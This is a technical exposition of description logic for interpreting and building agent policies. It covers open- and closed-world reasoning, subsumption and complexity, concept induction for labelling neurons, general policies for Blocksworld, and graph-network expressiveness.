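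An agent with a partial view usually needs to combine open-world and closed-world readings. In the grid example, a square is draughty exactly when an adjacent square contains a pit (Draughty ≡ ∃adjacent.Pit). The facts list three neighbours for the draughty square (2,1), and the still air in (1,2) rules out a pit in each of them except (3,1). An open-world reasoner still cannot conclude Pit((3,1)), because (2,1) might have a fourth neighbour that the facts leave out. The agent knows the layout of the grid but not where the pits are, so the ontology should treat *adjacent* as closed and *Pit* as open. Pit((3,1)) then follows. The agent also knows what it carries, so *heldBy* can be closed as well, and closing it alone is enough to make d1 not passable in the example with the missing fact.

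Lutz, Seylan and Wolter (2018) studied this mixture in *The Data Complexity of Ontology-Mediated Queries with Closed Predicates*. In EL and DL-Lite, two deliberately simple logics, the time to answer a query normally grows only polynomially with the number of facts. But with some names closed, even quite restricted queries can become coNP-hard, which means that no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. They also proved that, in these logics, an ontology keeps every query easy to answer only if closing the names never changes an answer on consistent data. Individual queries can still be easy with other ontologies, and an agent that asks the same few queries at every step needs only those queries to be easy.

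In *Partially Finite Model Reasoning in Description Logics*, Gogacz, Murlak and colleagues (2026) explore a weaker requirement, that a chosen concept must have finitely many members. This would fit a game with an unknown but limited number of keys. They worked out the complexity of reasoning under this requirement for an extension of ALC but have not tried the approach on an agent.

A rule for choosing actions can also depend on what the reasoner can prove. In *Automated Planning with Ontologies under Coherence Update Semantics* (Borgwardt, Nhu and Röger, 2025), for example, a robot may move a block if the ontology does not entail that something is on top of it. In the grid, the rule "enter a cell unless it provably holds a pit" lets the agent explore. Requiring proof that the cell is free of pits keeps the agent safe but may leave it stuck. Anyone who builds a shield from an open-world ontology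 has to choose between these two rules.

### A hierarchy that nobody wrote down

A DL concept D *subsumes* another, C, if Cᴵ is a subset of Dᴵ in every model of the ontology. Suppose the TBox contains RedKey ⊑ Key, the definition of PassableDoor and two more definitions:

- KeyedDoor ≡ Door ⊓ ∃opensWith.Key
- RedPassableDoor ≡ Door ⊓ ∃opensWith.(RedKey ⊓ ∃heldBy.Agent)

A reasoner can place RedPassableDoor under PassableDoor, PassableDoor under KeyedDoor, and KeyedDoor under Door, even though no statement relates the three kinds of door to each other. Computing every such relation between the names in an ontology is called *classification*.

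EL keeps only ⊤, "and" and "some" from ALC. Its standard algorithm first names the inner expressions, here perhaps HeldKey and HeldRedKey. It then applies a small set of rules until they yield nothing new, and one run produces the whole hierarchy. Every HeldRedKey is a HeldKey, because it is a RedKey and therefore a Key, and an agent holds it. Every RedPassableDoor is a PassableDoor, because it is a door that opens with some HeldRedKey and hence with some HeldKey.

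ALC also has "or" and "not", and reasoners for it usually use a *tableau* method, which searches for a counterexample. To test whether KeyedDoor subsumes PassableDoor, the reasoner tries to construct an object x that is a PassableDoor but not a KeyedDoor. Because x is a PassableDoor, it is a door and opens with some key y. Because x is not a KeyedDoor, it either is not a door or opens with no key. Both options contradict the earlier facts about x, so there is no counterexample and the subsumption holds.

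A statement such as Room ⊑ ∃leadsTo.Room would make this procedure run forever, since every new room requires another. *Hypertableau Reasoning for Description Logics* (2014) describes the usual solution, *blocking*, in which the program stops expanding an object once it matches an earlier one closely enough.

Description logic provides a way to derive relations between concepts, which the AlphaZero probes lacked. Given definitions of "fork" and "threat", a reasoner could work out whether every fork is a threat. The resulting hierarchy describes the definitions, though, and a network may not follow it. One test is to look for a door that activates a policy's pattern for RedPassableDoor but not its pattern for PassableDoor. If there is such a door, at least one of the patterns does not match its definition.

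### Evaluating an expression and reasoning from an ontology

Finding which objects satisfy an expression in a single, finite, fully known state is much easier than finding what follows from an ontology. A statement follows from an ontology if it is true in all of the ontology's models. There are infinitely many of these, and some may have infinitely many objects.

The first task takes little computation. To evaluate PassableDoor in the state with two doors, a program computes ∃heldBy.Agent = {k1}, keeps only the keys, which leaves {k1}, finds what opens with k1, and keeps only the doors, which leaves {d1}. Each operator takes at most one pass over the recorded objects or pairs. *Learning Description Logic Formulas via Gradient Descent* (Dornhege, 2026) draws the same contrast between evaluation, which is generally efficient, and subsumption, which is tractable only in restricted logics. If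 all the facts are in a database and the closed-world assumption holds, any ALC expression can be translated into an ordinary database query, and *Concept Learning in Description Logics* (Ngonga, 2023) gives the translation for each operator.

The difficulty of the second task depends on the logic. The table gives the known worst cases. The figures for ALC come from de Haan, and the others come from Krisnadhi and Hitzler.

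| Logic | Complexity of reasoning | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| EL | polynomial time | feasible for very large ontologies |
| ALC, with no TBox or only non-circular definitions | PSPACE-complete | modest memory, but known methods can take exponential time |
| ALC, with any TBox | EXPTIME-complete | some inputs certainly need exponential time |
| SROIQ, the logic behind OWL 2 | N2EXPTIME-complete | doubly exponential time, even for an idealised machine that always guesses right |

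PassableDoor needs only "and" and "some", so it belongs to EL. Many large medical and biological vocabularies also belong to EL, including the Gene Ontology, which has about 50,000 classes. The pit argument cannot be expressed in EL because it depends on a negative fact and on eliminating alternatives. EL also cannot express that every key is red, green or blue. Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit with *Moose*, which uses an extended EL ontology to train image classifiers (not policies). They added clauses from outside the logic to handle categories that together cover every case.

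Having fewer operators does not always make reasoning easier. FL₀ has only ⊤, "and" and "all", yet reasoning in it with a TBox is as hard as in full ALC.

SROIQ adds features including counting, inverse roles and expressions that name a particular individual. John and Koopmann use counting for a robot with two hands. Once the robot holds two different blocks, the reasoner classifies it as FullHands, and the planner can use that classification. All these complexity classes describe worst cases, and reasoners often do far better on the ontologies people write in practice.

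### Compared with other logical languages

The neuron formulas use *propositional* logic, which treats each statement as a single unit and cannot refer to the objects in it. With ten doors and ten keys, "the agent can pass some door" therefore takes a hundred clauses, one for each pair of door and key. The ALC definition of PassableDoor stays the same when someone adds an eleventh key.

A *logic program*, written in a language such as Prolog or Datalog, consists of if-then rules with variables. The definition of a passable door becomes the rule "D is passable if D is a door, D opens with K, K is a key, A holds K and A is an agent." It gives the same result on the five facts. But rules can also repeat variables in ways that ALC cannot express. For example, "The agent that faces this door holds a key to it" requires the same agent to face the door and hold the key. The closest ALC expression,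 with a role facedBy, is Door ⊓ ∃facedBy.Agent ⊓ ∃opensWith.(Key ⊓ ∃heldBy.Agent), which is also true if one agent faces the door and another holds the key.

The colour rule of the grid raises the same problem. "D opens with K if both have colour C" is one line of Datalog, but an ALC TBox cannot derive new pairs for a role, so the opensWith facts must be supplied separately. Some larger logics can derive such pairs with *role chains*. Krötzsch and colleagues use one to derive that a parent's brother is an uncle. A chain from a door to its colour, and from that colour to everything that has it, would link each door to its matching keys.

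ALC can refer to objects that nobody has identified. Door ⊑ ∃opensWith.Key and Door(d2) together imply that a key to d2 exists, even if the agent has never seen one, which could give it a reason to look for the key. A plain Datalog rule cannot introduce a new object. In ALC, a negative statement also has to be proved, whereas in Prolog "not P" succeeds when the attempt to prove P fails. According to *Polynomial Rewritings from Expressive Description Logics with Closed Predicates* (2019), systems that combine description logics with rules usually keep this division, applying the closed-world assumption to the names that belong to the rules and leaving the description-logic names open.

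Full *first-order logic* can express all of this. The definition of PassableDoor turns into

$$\mathit{Door}(x) \wedge \exists y\,\big(\mathit{opensWith}(x,y) \wedge \mathit{Key}(y) \wedge \exists z\,(\mathit{heldBy}(y,z) \wedge \mathit{Agent}(z))\big)$$

and the shared agent and the shared colour are no problem. The cost is that first-order logic is undecidable: no program can settle, for every set of statements, whether another statement follows. Most description logics are fragments of it chosen so that a program always can. ALC is also a notational variant of a modal logic, which makes it a close relative of epistemic logic.

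### What the standard logics leave out

An ABox describes a single moment. ALC cannot express that a door was open one step ago, or that the agent has held a key since it entered the room. Temporal description logics can express such facts, but they are separate and larger formalisms.

Description logic also lacks actions, and adding them is difficult. In an example from Borgwardt and colleagues, block b1 stands on b2, and the ontology allows a block to stand on only one other. A robot then moves b1 onto b3. Adding the new fact alone makes the ontology inconsistent, but deleting the old one as well loses the fact that b2 is a block, which followed only from b1 standing on it. Their update rule deletes whatever conflicts with the new fact and keeps what the deleted facts implied. They built it for planning programs with handwritten actions, but a reasoner running alongside a learned policy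 would need something similar at every step.

An ABox either contains a fact or does not, so it cannot record a probe's estimate that an object is a key with probability 0.8. Using that estimate requires either a threshold or a probabilistic extension, such as the one in *The Probabilistic Description Logic BALC* (2020).

Roles relate exactly two objects, while predicates in planning languages and logic programs can relate any number. "Agent a unlocks door d1 with key k1" involves three. The usual workaround is to treat the unlocking as an object, u1, with one role to the agent, one to the door and one to the key. This is easy to express in the logic, but u1 is an event with no location on the screen, so it is harder to say which observations or activations should count as detecting it.

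## Turning network activations into description-logic expressions

A person wrote the definition of PassableDoor, but *class expression learning*, also known as concept induction, produces such definitions automatically. A program receives an ontology and two lists of objects, and searches for a DL concept that covers the objects on the first list and excludes those on the second. Researchers can apply it to a neural network by using a neuron's activations to sort objects into the two lists. The search resembles the one Jiang and colleagues ran for their blackjack neurons, but the expressions can contain roles, and the program can use anything that can be inferred from the ontology.

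### The task

Let K be the ontology, P the positive examples and N the negative ones. The program looks for an expression E such that

$$K \models E(p)\ \text{ for all } p \in P \qquad\text{and}\qquad K \not\models E(n)\ \text{ for all } n \in N$$

Here K ⊨ E(p) means E(p) follows from K. If no expression meets both conditions, the program returns the closest one it has found.

E must provably apply to each positive example, but for a negative example it is enough that no proof exists. This difference matters for expressions with "not". Suppose a neuron is active when the agent is in front of a door it cannot pass. The natural description is Door ⊓ ¬∃opensWith.∃heldBy.Agent, but an open-world reasoner given only a plain list of facts cannot prove that this description applies to any door, so finding it requires a closed-world reasoner.

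To fill the two lists, researchers usually run many inputs through the network and record the neuron's highest activation. Inputs that reach at least 80% of this maximum become positive examples, those at 20% or less become negative examples, and the rest are left out. The resulting expression describes what separates strong activation from weak, and it may describe intermediate activations poorly.

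For a policy, we also have to decide what counts as an example, because an activation belongs to a whole state while PassableDoor describes a door. One option is to use the door in front of the agent as the example. Another is to treat each state as an object with roles that link it to its contents, so that ∃doorAhead.PassableDoor describes states with a passable door ahead.

### Searching from the general to the specific

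Most programs start from ⊤, which covers everything, and make it more specific step by step. They rely on a *downward refinement operator*, a function ρ that maps each expression to a set of expressions it subsumes:

$$\rho(C) \subseteq \{D \mid D \sqsubseteq C\}$$

*Neuro-Symbolic Class Expression Learning* (Demir and Ngonga Ngomo, 2023) gives the example of people who have a sister. The search can pass from "person" to "person with a sibling" and then to "person with a female sibling". At each step, the program scores the new expressions, then refines the best expression it has not already refined.

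According to *Explainable Benchmarking through the Lense of Concept Learning* (2025), this procedure is guaranteed to find a perfect expression if one exists and the operator can reach every expression from ⊤. The guarantee doesn't limit how long the search may take. *SAT-Based PAC Learning of Description Logic Concepts* (2023) notes that, for one family of operators, some refinement chains are too long to be bounded by any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Some early systems worked in the opposite direction, generalising from individual examples. *EvoLearner* (2021) reports the standard objection that these systems produce overly specific expressions that fit accidents in the data.

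The usual score is F₁, which is 1 for a perfect expression and 0 for one that covers no positive example:

$$F_1 = \frac{\text{positives covered}}{\text{positives covered} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{negatives covered} + \text{positives missed})}$$

CELOE, a widely used learner from the software package DL-Learner, adjusts such a quality measure Q when it decides where to search next. If D is a refinement of C, and |D| is the length of D, then D scores

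$$\varphi(C, D) = Q(D) + \lambda\,\big[Q(D) - Q(C)\big] - \beta\,|D|$$

The middle term rewards an improvement over C, and the last term penalises length.

For an example, take six recorded situations from the grid, each with its own agent, keys and door ahead. The activations are invented.

| Door ahead | Its key | Activation, as a share of the maximum | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | held by the agent | 0.97 | P |
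| d2 | held by the agent | 0.91 | P |
| d3 | held by the agent | 0.85 | P |
| d4 | on the floor; the agent holds nothing | 0.04 | N |
| d5 | on the floor; the agent holds a different key | 0.12 | N |
| d6 | does not exist | 0.02 | N |

The next table compares three candidates using F₁ as the quality measure, with λ = 0 and β = 0.02. Each name, role and operator adds 1 to a candidate's length.

| Expression | Length | Doors covered | F₁ | Score φ |
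|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 1 | d1 to d6 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Door ⊓ ∃opensWith.Key | 5 | d1 to d5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Door ⊓ ∃opensWith.(Key ⊓ ∃heldBy.Agent) | 9 | d1 to d3 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The definition of PassableDoor scores highest despite its length. If the length penalty β were 0.05, its score would fall to 0.55 and Door would score highest, at 0.62. The result also depends on the examples. Without d5, "a door that faces an agent with a key" would fit equally well, even though it doesn't require the key to belong to that door.

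The expression ∃opensWith.∃heldBy.⊤, "anything that opens with something that is held", scores higher than PassableDoor. It also separates the two lists perfectly, and its length of only 5 gives it a score of 0.90. If the ontology states that only doors open with anything, that only keys open them and that only agents hold things, a reasoner can prove that the two expressions are equivalent. Without these axioms, a chest that opens with a held crowbar could satisfy the shorter expression but not PassableDoor. The six examples are not enough to determine which expression describes the neuron, and the penalty favors the shorter one regardless of what the network computes.

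How well an expression generalises to new examples also depends on details of the search. *SAT-Based PAC Learning* compares two closely related refinement operators for EL expressions. Both have all the properties theorists usually want, but only one gives a learner that generalises from a reasonable number of examples. The analysis does not extend to full systems such as CELOE, because their extra heuristics make them hard to study this way.

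### Faster learners

A network may have thousands of neurons, and each needs its own search. DL-Learner calls a reasoner for every candidate expression. ECII, the program from *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (2018), calls the reasoner only once per run but considers a narrower range of expressions. According to *Semantics-Aware Caching for Concept Learning* (2026), EvoLearner turns random walks through the recorded facts into expressions, then improves them with an evolutionary method.

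Demir and Ngonga Ngomo's system, DRILL, uses reinforcement learning to choose the next refinement. They object that CELOE scores refinements only one step ahead. Suppose d6 also had a key on the floor. Moving from Door to Door ⊓ ∃opensWith.Key would then exclude nothing and lower the score from 0.65 to 0.57, although it leads towards the right answer. DRILL treats the current expression as a state and a refinement as an action. The reward is CELOE's score, or a fixed maximum for a perfect expression. A deep Q-network picks the refinements, so the search can favour one that improves the score only after further steps.

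The Q-network takes four averaged vectors as input, not the expression itself. The vectors represent the objects that the current expression covers, the objects that the refinement covers, the positive examples and the negative examples. Demir and Ngonga Ngomo generated training problems by picking random expressions and listing the objects each one covers. On 390 test problems from four benchmark datasets, DRILL reached its goal at least 2.7 times as fast as the learners in DL-Learner.

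*Neural Class Expression Synthesis* (2021) replaces the search with a trained network that takes the examples and generates an expression, much as a translation system generates a sentence. *Fast Neuro-Symbolic Approaches for Class Expression Learning* (Kouagou, 2025) extends this method with a version for a richer logic than ALC and another, ROCES, that works better when the number of examples varies. ROCES might suit neurons, since some are strongly active on only a few inputs. On benchmark datasets, these systems ran up to 10,000 times faster than earlier methods, with competitive accuracy.

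DRILL and the synthesis networks are themselves opaque, but this matters less than it would for a network that explains another network in free text, because anyone can evaluate the resulting expression on the examples and count the errors. However, they cannot tell from this count whether a slower search would have found a better expression.

### Labels for neurons in image classifiers

The main application of concept induction to neurons comes from Pascal Hitzler's group at Kansas State University. In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier network, not a policy, that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathroom, highway and street. Their ontology was a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. They linked each photograph to the ontology by matching the names of objects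 that people had marked in the photograph to class names, accepting only exact matches.

They ran 1,370 photographs through the network and applied ECII to the 64 neurons of a late layer, with the thresholds of 80% and 20%. Fifty neurons were active at all, and each received a label. Some labels join two names, as in Footboard ⊓ Chain. Because the examples are whole photographs, this label describes a picture that shows both a footboard and a chain, but not how the two are related. The labels therefore use the hierarchy but not the roles that distinguish description logic from simple "and" and "or".

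Dalal and colleagues then searched Google Images for each label and showed the results to the network. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the new pictures activated the neuron, and 20 of the 50 labels passed. Their table captions define "activated" as above 80% of the maximum, but the percentages match those they report elsewhere for any activation above zero. For 19 of the 20 confirmed labels, a further set of pictures activated the neuron significantly more strongly than pictures for other labels did. The "crosswalk" neuron was activated by 165 of 186 new crosswalk pictures (89%), compared with 29% of the other pictures.

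The scores from the search gave almost no warning of which labels would fail. All 50 were at least 0.96, including 0.999 for a neuron with the label "paper towels, jar", which none of the 87 new pictures activated. Part of the reason may lie in the measure, which Dalal and colleagues call coverage:

$$\text{coverage}(E) = \frac{|\{p \in P : K \models E(p)\}| + |\{n \in N : K \not\models E(n)\}|}{|P \cup N|}$$

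High coverage is weak evidence when negative examples far outnumber positive ones. With 10 positive and 990 negative examples, for instance, an expression that applies to nothing has a coverage of 0.99 but an F₁ of 0. The search also chooses among two million classes, so it has many chances to fit a few pictures by accident.

A confirmed label can still be too narrow or too broad, because the 80% rule doesn't count other pictures that activate the neuron. The neuron labelled "central reservation" responded to 96% of the pictures for that label, but also to 85% of all the others. Dalal and colleagues also had GPT-4 propose labels from the names of the objects in the photographs. For the crosswalk neuron it proposed "street scene", and 92% of street scenes activated the neuron, compared with 30% of other pictures. The figures for "crosswalk" are nearly the same, so the test doesn't show whether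 the neuron responds to crosswalks or to streets. More of GPT-4's labels passed than ECII's, 27 in all, but many repeated broad terms such as "living room". People also found GPT-4's labels easier to understand.

Combining neurons made the labels more specific. A single neuron with the label "skyscraper" responded to 70% of the pictures that showed something else. Four neurons associated with skyscrapers were active together for only 13% of those pictures, but for 81% of the pictures of skyscrapers. This suggests that the network spreads the concept over several neurons, and that a method that labels neurons one at a time will describe each poorly.

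Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) repeated the procedure with a different network and set of photographs in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of these showed a significant difference in activation. Six neurons received the label "snowy mountain", also one of the ten categories the network had learned to output. The method evidently transfers to a second classifier, but the shared label does not explain what each of the six neurons contributes.

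A third study, *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026), does use roles. It analysed classifiers of crops, weeds and flowers, describing small patches of each image by measurements of texture, edges and shape, and ran CELOE with a closed-world reasoner. A typical expression covers patches that have some texture measurement between 0.105 and 0.150. Of 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a group of measurements, 48,013 were tested statistically on new images, and 13,164 passed. The pass rate averaged 40% in the middle layers and 12% in the deep ones. The lower rate may mean that deep layers track objects more than textures, but the comparison is uneven because the two most successful groups of measurements were tried only in the middle layers.

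None of these studies establishes that a neuron's labelled property affects the network's output, and Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi say this about their own results. Establishing it would require intervening on the neurons.

The method needs annotated inputs, which *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) names as a drawback because people have to mark the objects in every photograph. Applying the method to a policy would remove this obstacle, since a simulator can list the objects and relations in each state automatically. The simulator can also generate new test states in which a label is true and a rival label is false, which is far more exact than a web search for "crosswalk".

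### Whether the hierarchy belongs to the network

If one neuron is labelled "skyscraper" and another "building", a reasoner can derive that every skyscraper is a building. It derives this from Wikipedia, so it would reach the same conclusion even if the network treated the two concepts as unrelated.

The earlier check on RedPassableDoor and PassableDoor suggests a general test. Let Z be the set of activation patterns that the network can produce, and let Z_C be those that count as the learned concept C. Then C is subsumed by D in the network only if

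$$Z_C \subseteq Z_D$$

If D subsumes C, every activation pattern that counts as C must also count as D. A single pattern in Z_C but outside Z_D refutes the claim. Recorded states cannot fully prove it, because subsumption covers all possible cases, including those the agent has not met.

The restriction to patterns the network can produce is essential when the concepts are linear probes. Each probe divides the whole activation space with a flat boundary. If two boundaries are not parallel, neither side of one can lie wholly inside a side of the other, so without the restriction no probe could be subsumed by another that points in a different direction. But many networks produce only activations of zero or more, which allows such probes to form a hierarchy. Suppose a pattern counts as "red key" when z₁ > 1 and as "key" when z₁ + z₂ > 1. The probes point in different directions, but since z₂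 is never negative, every pattern that counts as a red key also counts as a key.

A concept's boundary in activation space can be flat or curved. For each of 69 labels, Dalal and colleagues trained one classifier of each kind on all 64 activations, and both kinds averaged about 92% accuracy on new pictures. Each classifier marks out a region of activation space, so researchers could test whether one concept's region contains another's. Some methods for learning from ontologies represent each DL concept as a ball or box in a vector space, and subsumption as containment. Their training imposes the hierarchy, so its presence is not evidence that an ordinary policy would develop one.

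Two concepts can also pass the containment test trivially. The "central reservation" neuron is active for 85% of unrelated pictures, so nearly every other concept would appear to be a kind of central reservation. We therefore have to compare the result with how often D is active in general. The result also depends on the threshold: if the neuron counts as active only above 40% of its maximum, the share of unrelated pictures that activate it falls from 85% to 20%, and many apparent subsumptions would disappear. A convincing result would hold over a range of thresholds.

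Correlations in the recorded states can mislead this test just as they mislead probes. If every red door stands next to a wall, "red door" will look like a kind of "cell beside a wall". A containment may hold even in states built to separate the two concepts and still not affect the agent's decisions. Researchers could get stronger evidence by deleting the pattern for "key" and checking whether the agent also stops using red keys, as it should if its handling of red keys depends on the general concept.

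Disagreements between the two hierarchies may be the most useful result. Suppose every pattern that counts as "draughty cell" in the policy also counts as "cell with a pit". The ontology does not support this, because (2,1) has a draught but no pit. From this mismatch, an overseer would learn that the agent avoids safe cells and would know which belief-like pattern to examine.

### Concepts that the vocabulary lacks

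A learner can use only the names and roles it is given, so it may label an unfamiliar concept that the network has learned with the nearest familiar name. Dalal and colleagues chose two million classes partly to address this objection. Fewer of those classes are useful in practice, because a class can help separate the pictures only if it connects to an object that someone has marked in them. Labels such as "left foot, mouth" and "spatula, nuts" look like examples of this mislabeling, and both failed the confirmation test. The label "fire hydrant" did worse than chance, with 6% of fire-hydrant pictures activating the neuron compared with 13% of other pictures.

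Some learners can return an expression that names no specific concept. In the agricultural study, one group of shape measurements produced 7,759 expressions, all of them "Thing", the name for ⊤ in OWL. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi excluded these results from their tests. An overseer who sees "Thing" can tell that the vocabulary offers no useful description, which is better than seeing a confident wrong label. ECII's near-perfect coverage scores offered no such signal. For the crosswalk neuron, ECII gave "crosswalk" 0.994 and "bushes, bush" 0.993.

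Description logic can also build new concepts from existing ones. The learner in the grid did not need the name PassableDoor, because it could build that concept from doors, keys and who holds what. This works only if the vocabulary contains the necessary concepts and roles. Without the role heldBy, the best of the three candidates would be Door ⊓ ∃opensWith.Key, and an overseer might conclude that the neuron detects doors that have a key. In both of the errors, d4 and d5, the key exists but lies on the floor, so a person who looked at them could guess that the missing relation concerns where the key is.

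## Policies written in logical concepts

The methods described so far look for expressions that describe a trained network. Another approach builds the policy from description-logic expressions from the start, so nothing has to be translated afterwards. Planning researchers have done this for two decades, at first without neural networks. In more recent designs, a network learns the policy but is restricted to policies that a known logic can express.

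### Rules that solve every instance

A *planning domain* specifies which facts can hold and what the actions do. An *instance* adds particular objects, a starting state and a goal. In Blocksworld, the standard example, a hand holds at most one block. It can pick a block up from the table, put it down there, stack it on another block, or unstack it. An ordinary planner searches for a plan for one instance at a time. A *general policy* solves every instance of the domain, so a general policy for Blocksworld works for any number of blocks.

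A general policy cannot mention block 7, because another instance may have no block 7. It needs features that make sense in every instance, which DL concepts can supply. Mario Martín and Hector Geffner used them for this purpose in 2004, and Geffner, Blai Bonet and Guillem Francès later developed the kind of policy described here. In *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision* (2021), every property in the domain's definition becomes a concept name and every two-place relation becomes a role name. Names that matter for the goal also have a goal version, whose members stay the same throughout an instance. If the goal is to have x on y, the goal version of the role *on* contains just the pair (x, y).

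Take the task of clearing block x, which means removing everything on top of it. Two features are enough: H is true when the hand holds a block, and n is the number of blocks above x. Let *on* contain each pair (b, c) such that b rests directly on c. Its *transitive closure*, on⁺, also links b to every block further down the same tower. Then

$$n = \left|\left(\exists \mathit{on}^{+}.\{x\}\right)^{I}\right|$$

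where {x} stands for the set whose only member is x. ALC has neither transitive closure nor names for single objects, so this feature needs a larger logic. The policy consists of two rules:

$$\{\neg H,\; n>0\} \mapsto \{H,\; n\!\downarrow\} \qquad\qquad \{H,\; n>0\} \mapsto \{\neg H\}$$

The left side of each rule gives the condition for using it, and the right side gives the required effect on the features. n↓ means n must decrease. Any feature missing from the right side must keep its value. The rules don't specify actions, so the agent may take any action with the required effect.

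Suppose b stands on x and c stands on b.

| State | Blocks above x | n | Hand | Move that fits a rule | Possible move that fits no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c on b, b on x | b, c | 2 | empty | unstack c | none |
| b on x | b | 1 | holds c | put c on the table | stack c on b (n rises to 2) |
| b on x, c on the table | b | 1 | empty | unstack b | pick up c (n stays at 1) |
| c on the table | none | 0 | holds b | goal reached | |

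The second row requires n to keep its value because otherwise the agent could put c back on b, pick it up again and repeat this forever.

The rules work for every tower because the agent never gets stuck and eventually finishes. While n is above 0 and the hand is empty, the agent can unstack the top block of the tower over x, which fits the first rule. If the hand is full, it can put the block on the table, which fits the second. It eventually finishes because the first rule lowers n, no rule raises it, and the second rule empties the hand, so the first has to come next. From an empty hand, the agent finishes in 2n − 1 moves, which is 3 in the example. No plan is shorter, because all n blocks have to come off and the agent has to release each one before taking the next.

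This proof holds for towers of any height, which no number of test runs could establish. Working through it also shows that neither rule applies when x starts in the hand, because n is 0 but x does not count as clear. A third rule that empties the hand when n is 0 would fix this.

People do not have to write such rules by hand. The 2021 method generates a large pool of candidate features from the domain's vocabulary, then searches for a small set that separates good moves from bad ones on a few small instances. It also determines which moves are good, without being given labels. The size of the pool makes this difficult. Dornhege used a related search on a different set of puzzles and found that the number of candidates grew too fast to use the full logic at the depth the puzzles needed. The 2021 method also requires a complete list of facts about each state, in a vocabulary chosen in advance.

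### What a graph network can express

A neural network could avoid this search by computing the features itself. *Graph neural networks* are a natural choice because they accept any number of objects. Each object is a node with a vector of numbers, and links between nodes represent the roles. In every layer, each node adds up the vectors of its neighbours and combines the sum with its own vector. A simple version computes

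$$f^{(t)}(v) = \sigma\Big(W_1 f^{(t-1)}(v) + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} W_2 f^{(t-1)}(u)\Big)$$

where f⁽ᵗ⁾(v) is the vector of node v after layer t, 𝒩(v) is the set of its neighbours, W₁ and W₂ are learned weights, and σ is a fixed function such as one that clips every number to between 0 and 1.

One layer can evaluate ∃opensWith.HeldKey. Suppose one entry of each vector is 1 for a held key and 0 for anything else. The sum at a door is then the number of held keys that open it, and clipping turns any sum of 1 or more into 1. Subtracting 1 before clipping would test for at least two such keys. If a and b are each 0 or 1, clipping a + b − 1 gives "a and b", and 1 − a gives "not a". Each nested role takes one layer, so PassableDoor takes two.

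Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that a plain graph network can compute a first-order property of nodes on all graphs exactly when ALC, extended with "at least k", can express it. For such properties, suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Networks can also compute some properties that first-order logic cannot express, such as whether more red keys than blue ones open a door.

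The restriction excludes some simple first-order properties. For example, if a door has no links to any key, a plain network cannot determine at that door whether the level contains a key. Barceló and colleagues showed that it can if every layer also adds up the vectors of all nodes. On graphs with one kind of link, such a network can compute every property in C₂, the part of first-order logic that uses only two variables but allows counting.

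A graph network may still be unable to express a property that needs three variables. For example, two agents might each face a door and hold a key. In one state, each agent holds the key to the door in front of it. In another, the agents have swapped keys. If nothing else distinguishes the objects, a graph network cannot tell these states apart, however many layers it has. In both states, every door has one matching key and one agent facing it, every key has one matching door and one holder, and every agent holds one key and faces one door. Objects of the same kind therefore have identical vectors after every layer. As shown earlier, ALC cannot distinguish these states either.

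### Training graph networks as policies

Simon Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner tested in 2022 whether these limits appear in trained policies. They trained graph networks on small instances to predict the cost of the best plan from each state. An agent can use such a network by moving to the state with the lowest predicted cost. The networks yielded general, optimal policies in domains where two-variable features can express the lowest cost, but not in domains that need three variables. The learned features also corresponded closely to those in the exact formulas for the cost.

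This training was supervised, because the networks were given the correct costs. In 2023, the same researchers switched to reinforcement learning with an actor-critic method, which trains a policy together with an estimate of how good each state is. The policy chose among the possible next states, so its outputs did not depend on a fixed list of actions. It generalised almost as well as policies found by combinatorial search and did not need a pool of features.

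They traced the remaining failures to two causes, both largely unrelated to reinforcement learning. One was the limit on what graph networks can express. They overcame this limit by adding *derived predicates*, which combine existing relations into a new one. In the example with the swapped keys, a relation between each agent and a door it both faces and can open would be enough.

The other cause was a conflict between optimality and generality. Rewarding short solutions pushes the agent towards optimal ones, but some domains have no compact general policy that is optimal. In Blocksworld, for example, finding the shortest way to rearrange several towers is NP-hard, though finding a longer way is easy. Changing the cost that the agent minimises helped here.

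These results are the best evidence so far that description logic suits policies trained by reinforcement learning, because the limits of what the logic can express predicted where training would fail. However, the work does not produce a policy written as expressions.

### A network made of description-logic operations

Dornhege's *Neural Description Logic Machine* (NDLM) follows the structure of description logic more closely. It stores each concept as a list with one number per object and each role as a table with one number per pair of objects. It also computes new roles, whereas a graph network updates only its node vectors. Each layer first applies a fixed set of operations to all the concepts and roles it receives.

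| Operation | Result in description logic |
|---|---|
| combine a role with a concept | ∃R.C |
| combine two roles | the chain R∘S, such as "opens with a key held by" |
| transpose a role | the inverse role |
| collapse a role into a concept | the objects that the role links to something |
| spread a concept into a role | all pairs whose first object belongs to the concept |

A small trained layer then mixes the results for each object or pair, which allows it to compute "and", "or" and "not". In the *strict* version of the network, the first two operations use a maximum:

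$$(\exists R.C)_p = \max_k R_{pk}\,C_k \qquad\qquad (R \circ S)_{pq} = \max_k R_{pk}\,S_{kq}$$

The strict version also computes minimums. A *relaxed* version uses sums instead.

An NDLM can solve the swapped-keys problem. Chaining opensWith and heldBy gives a role that links each door to whoever holds its key. The network can then intersect this role with facedBy and keep the doors that still have a link. Dornhege tested the same ability on a standard pair of graphs, one ring of six nodes and two rings of three, which plain graph networks cannot tell apart. The strict version distinguished them in every configuration. It cannot count, so it failed to tell a node with four neighbours from one with three, but the relaxed version succeeded.

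Dornhege also proved that the strict version matches its description logic exactly. For every formula in the logic, some strict network computes the same set of objects or pairs in every finite state. A formula with operators nested d deep needs at most 2d layers. Conversely, every strict network with thresholded output has an equivalent formula.

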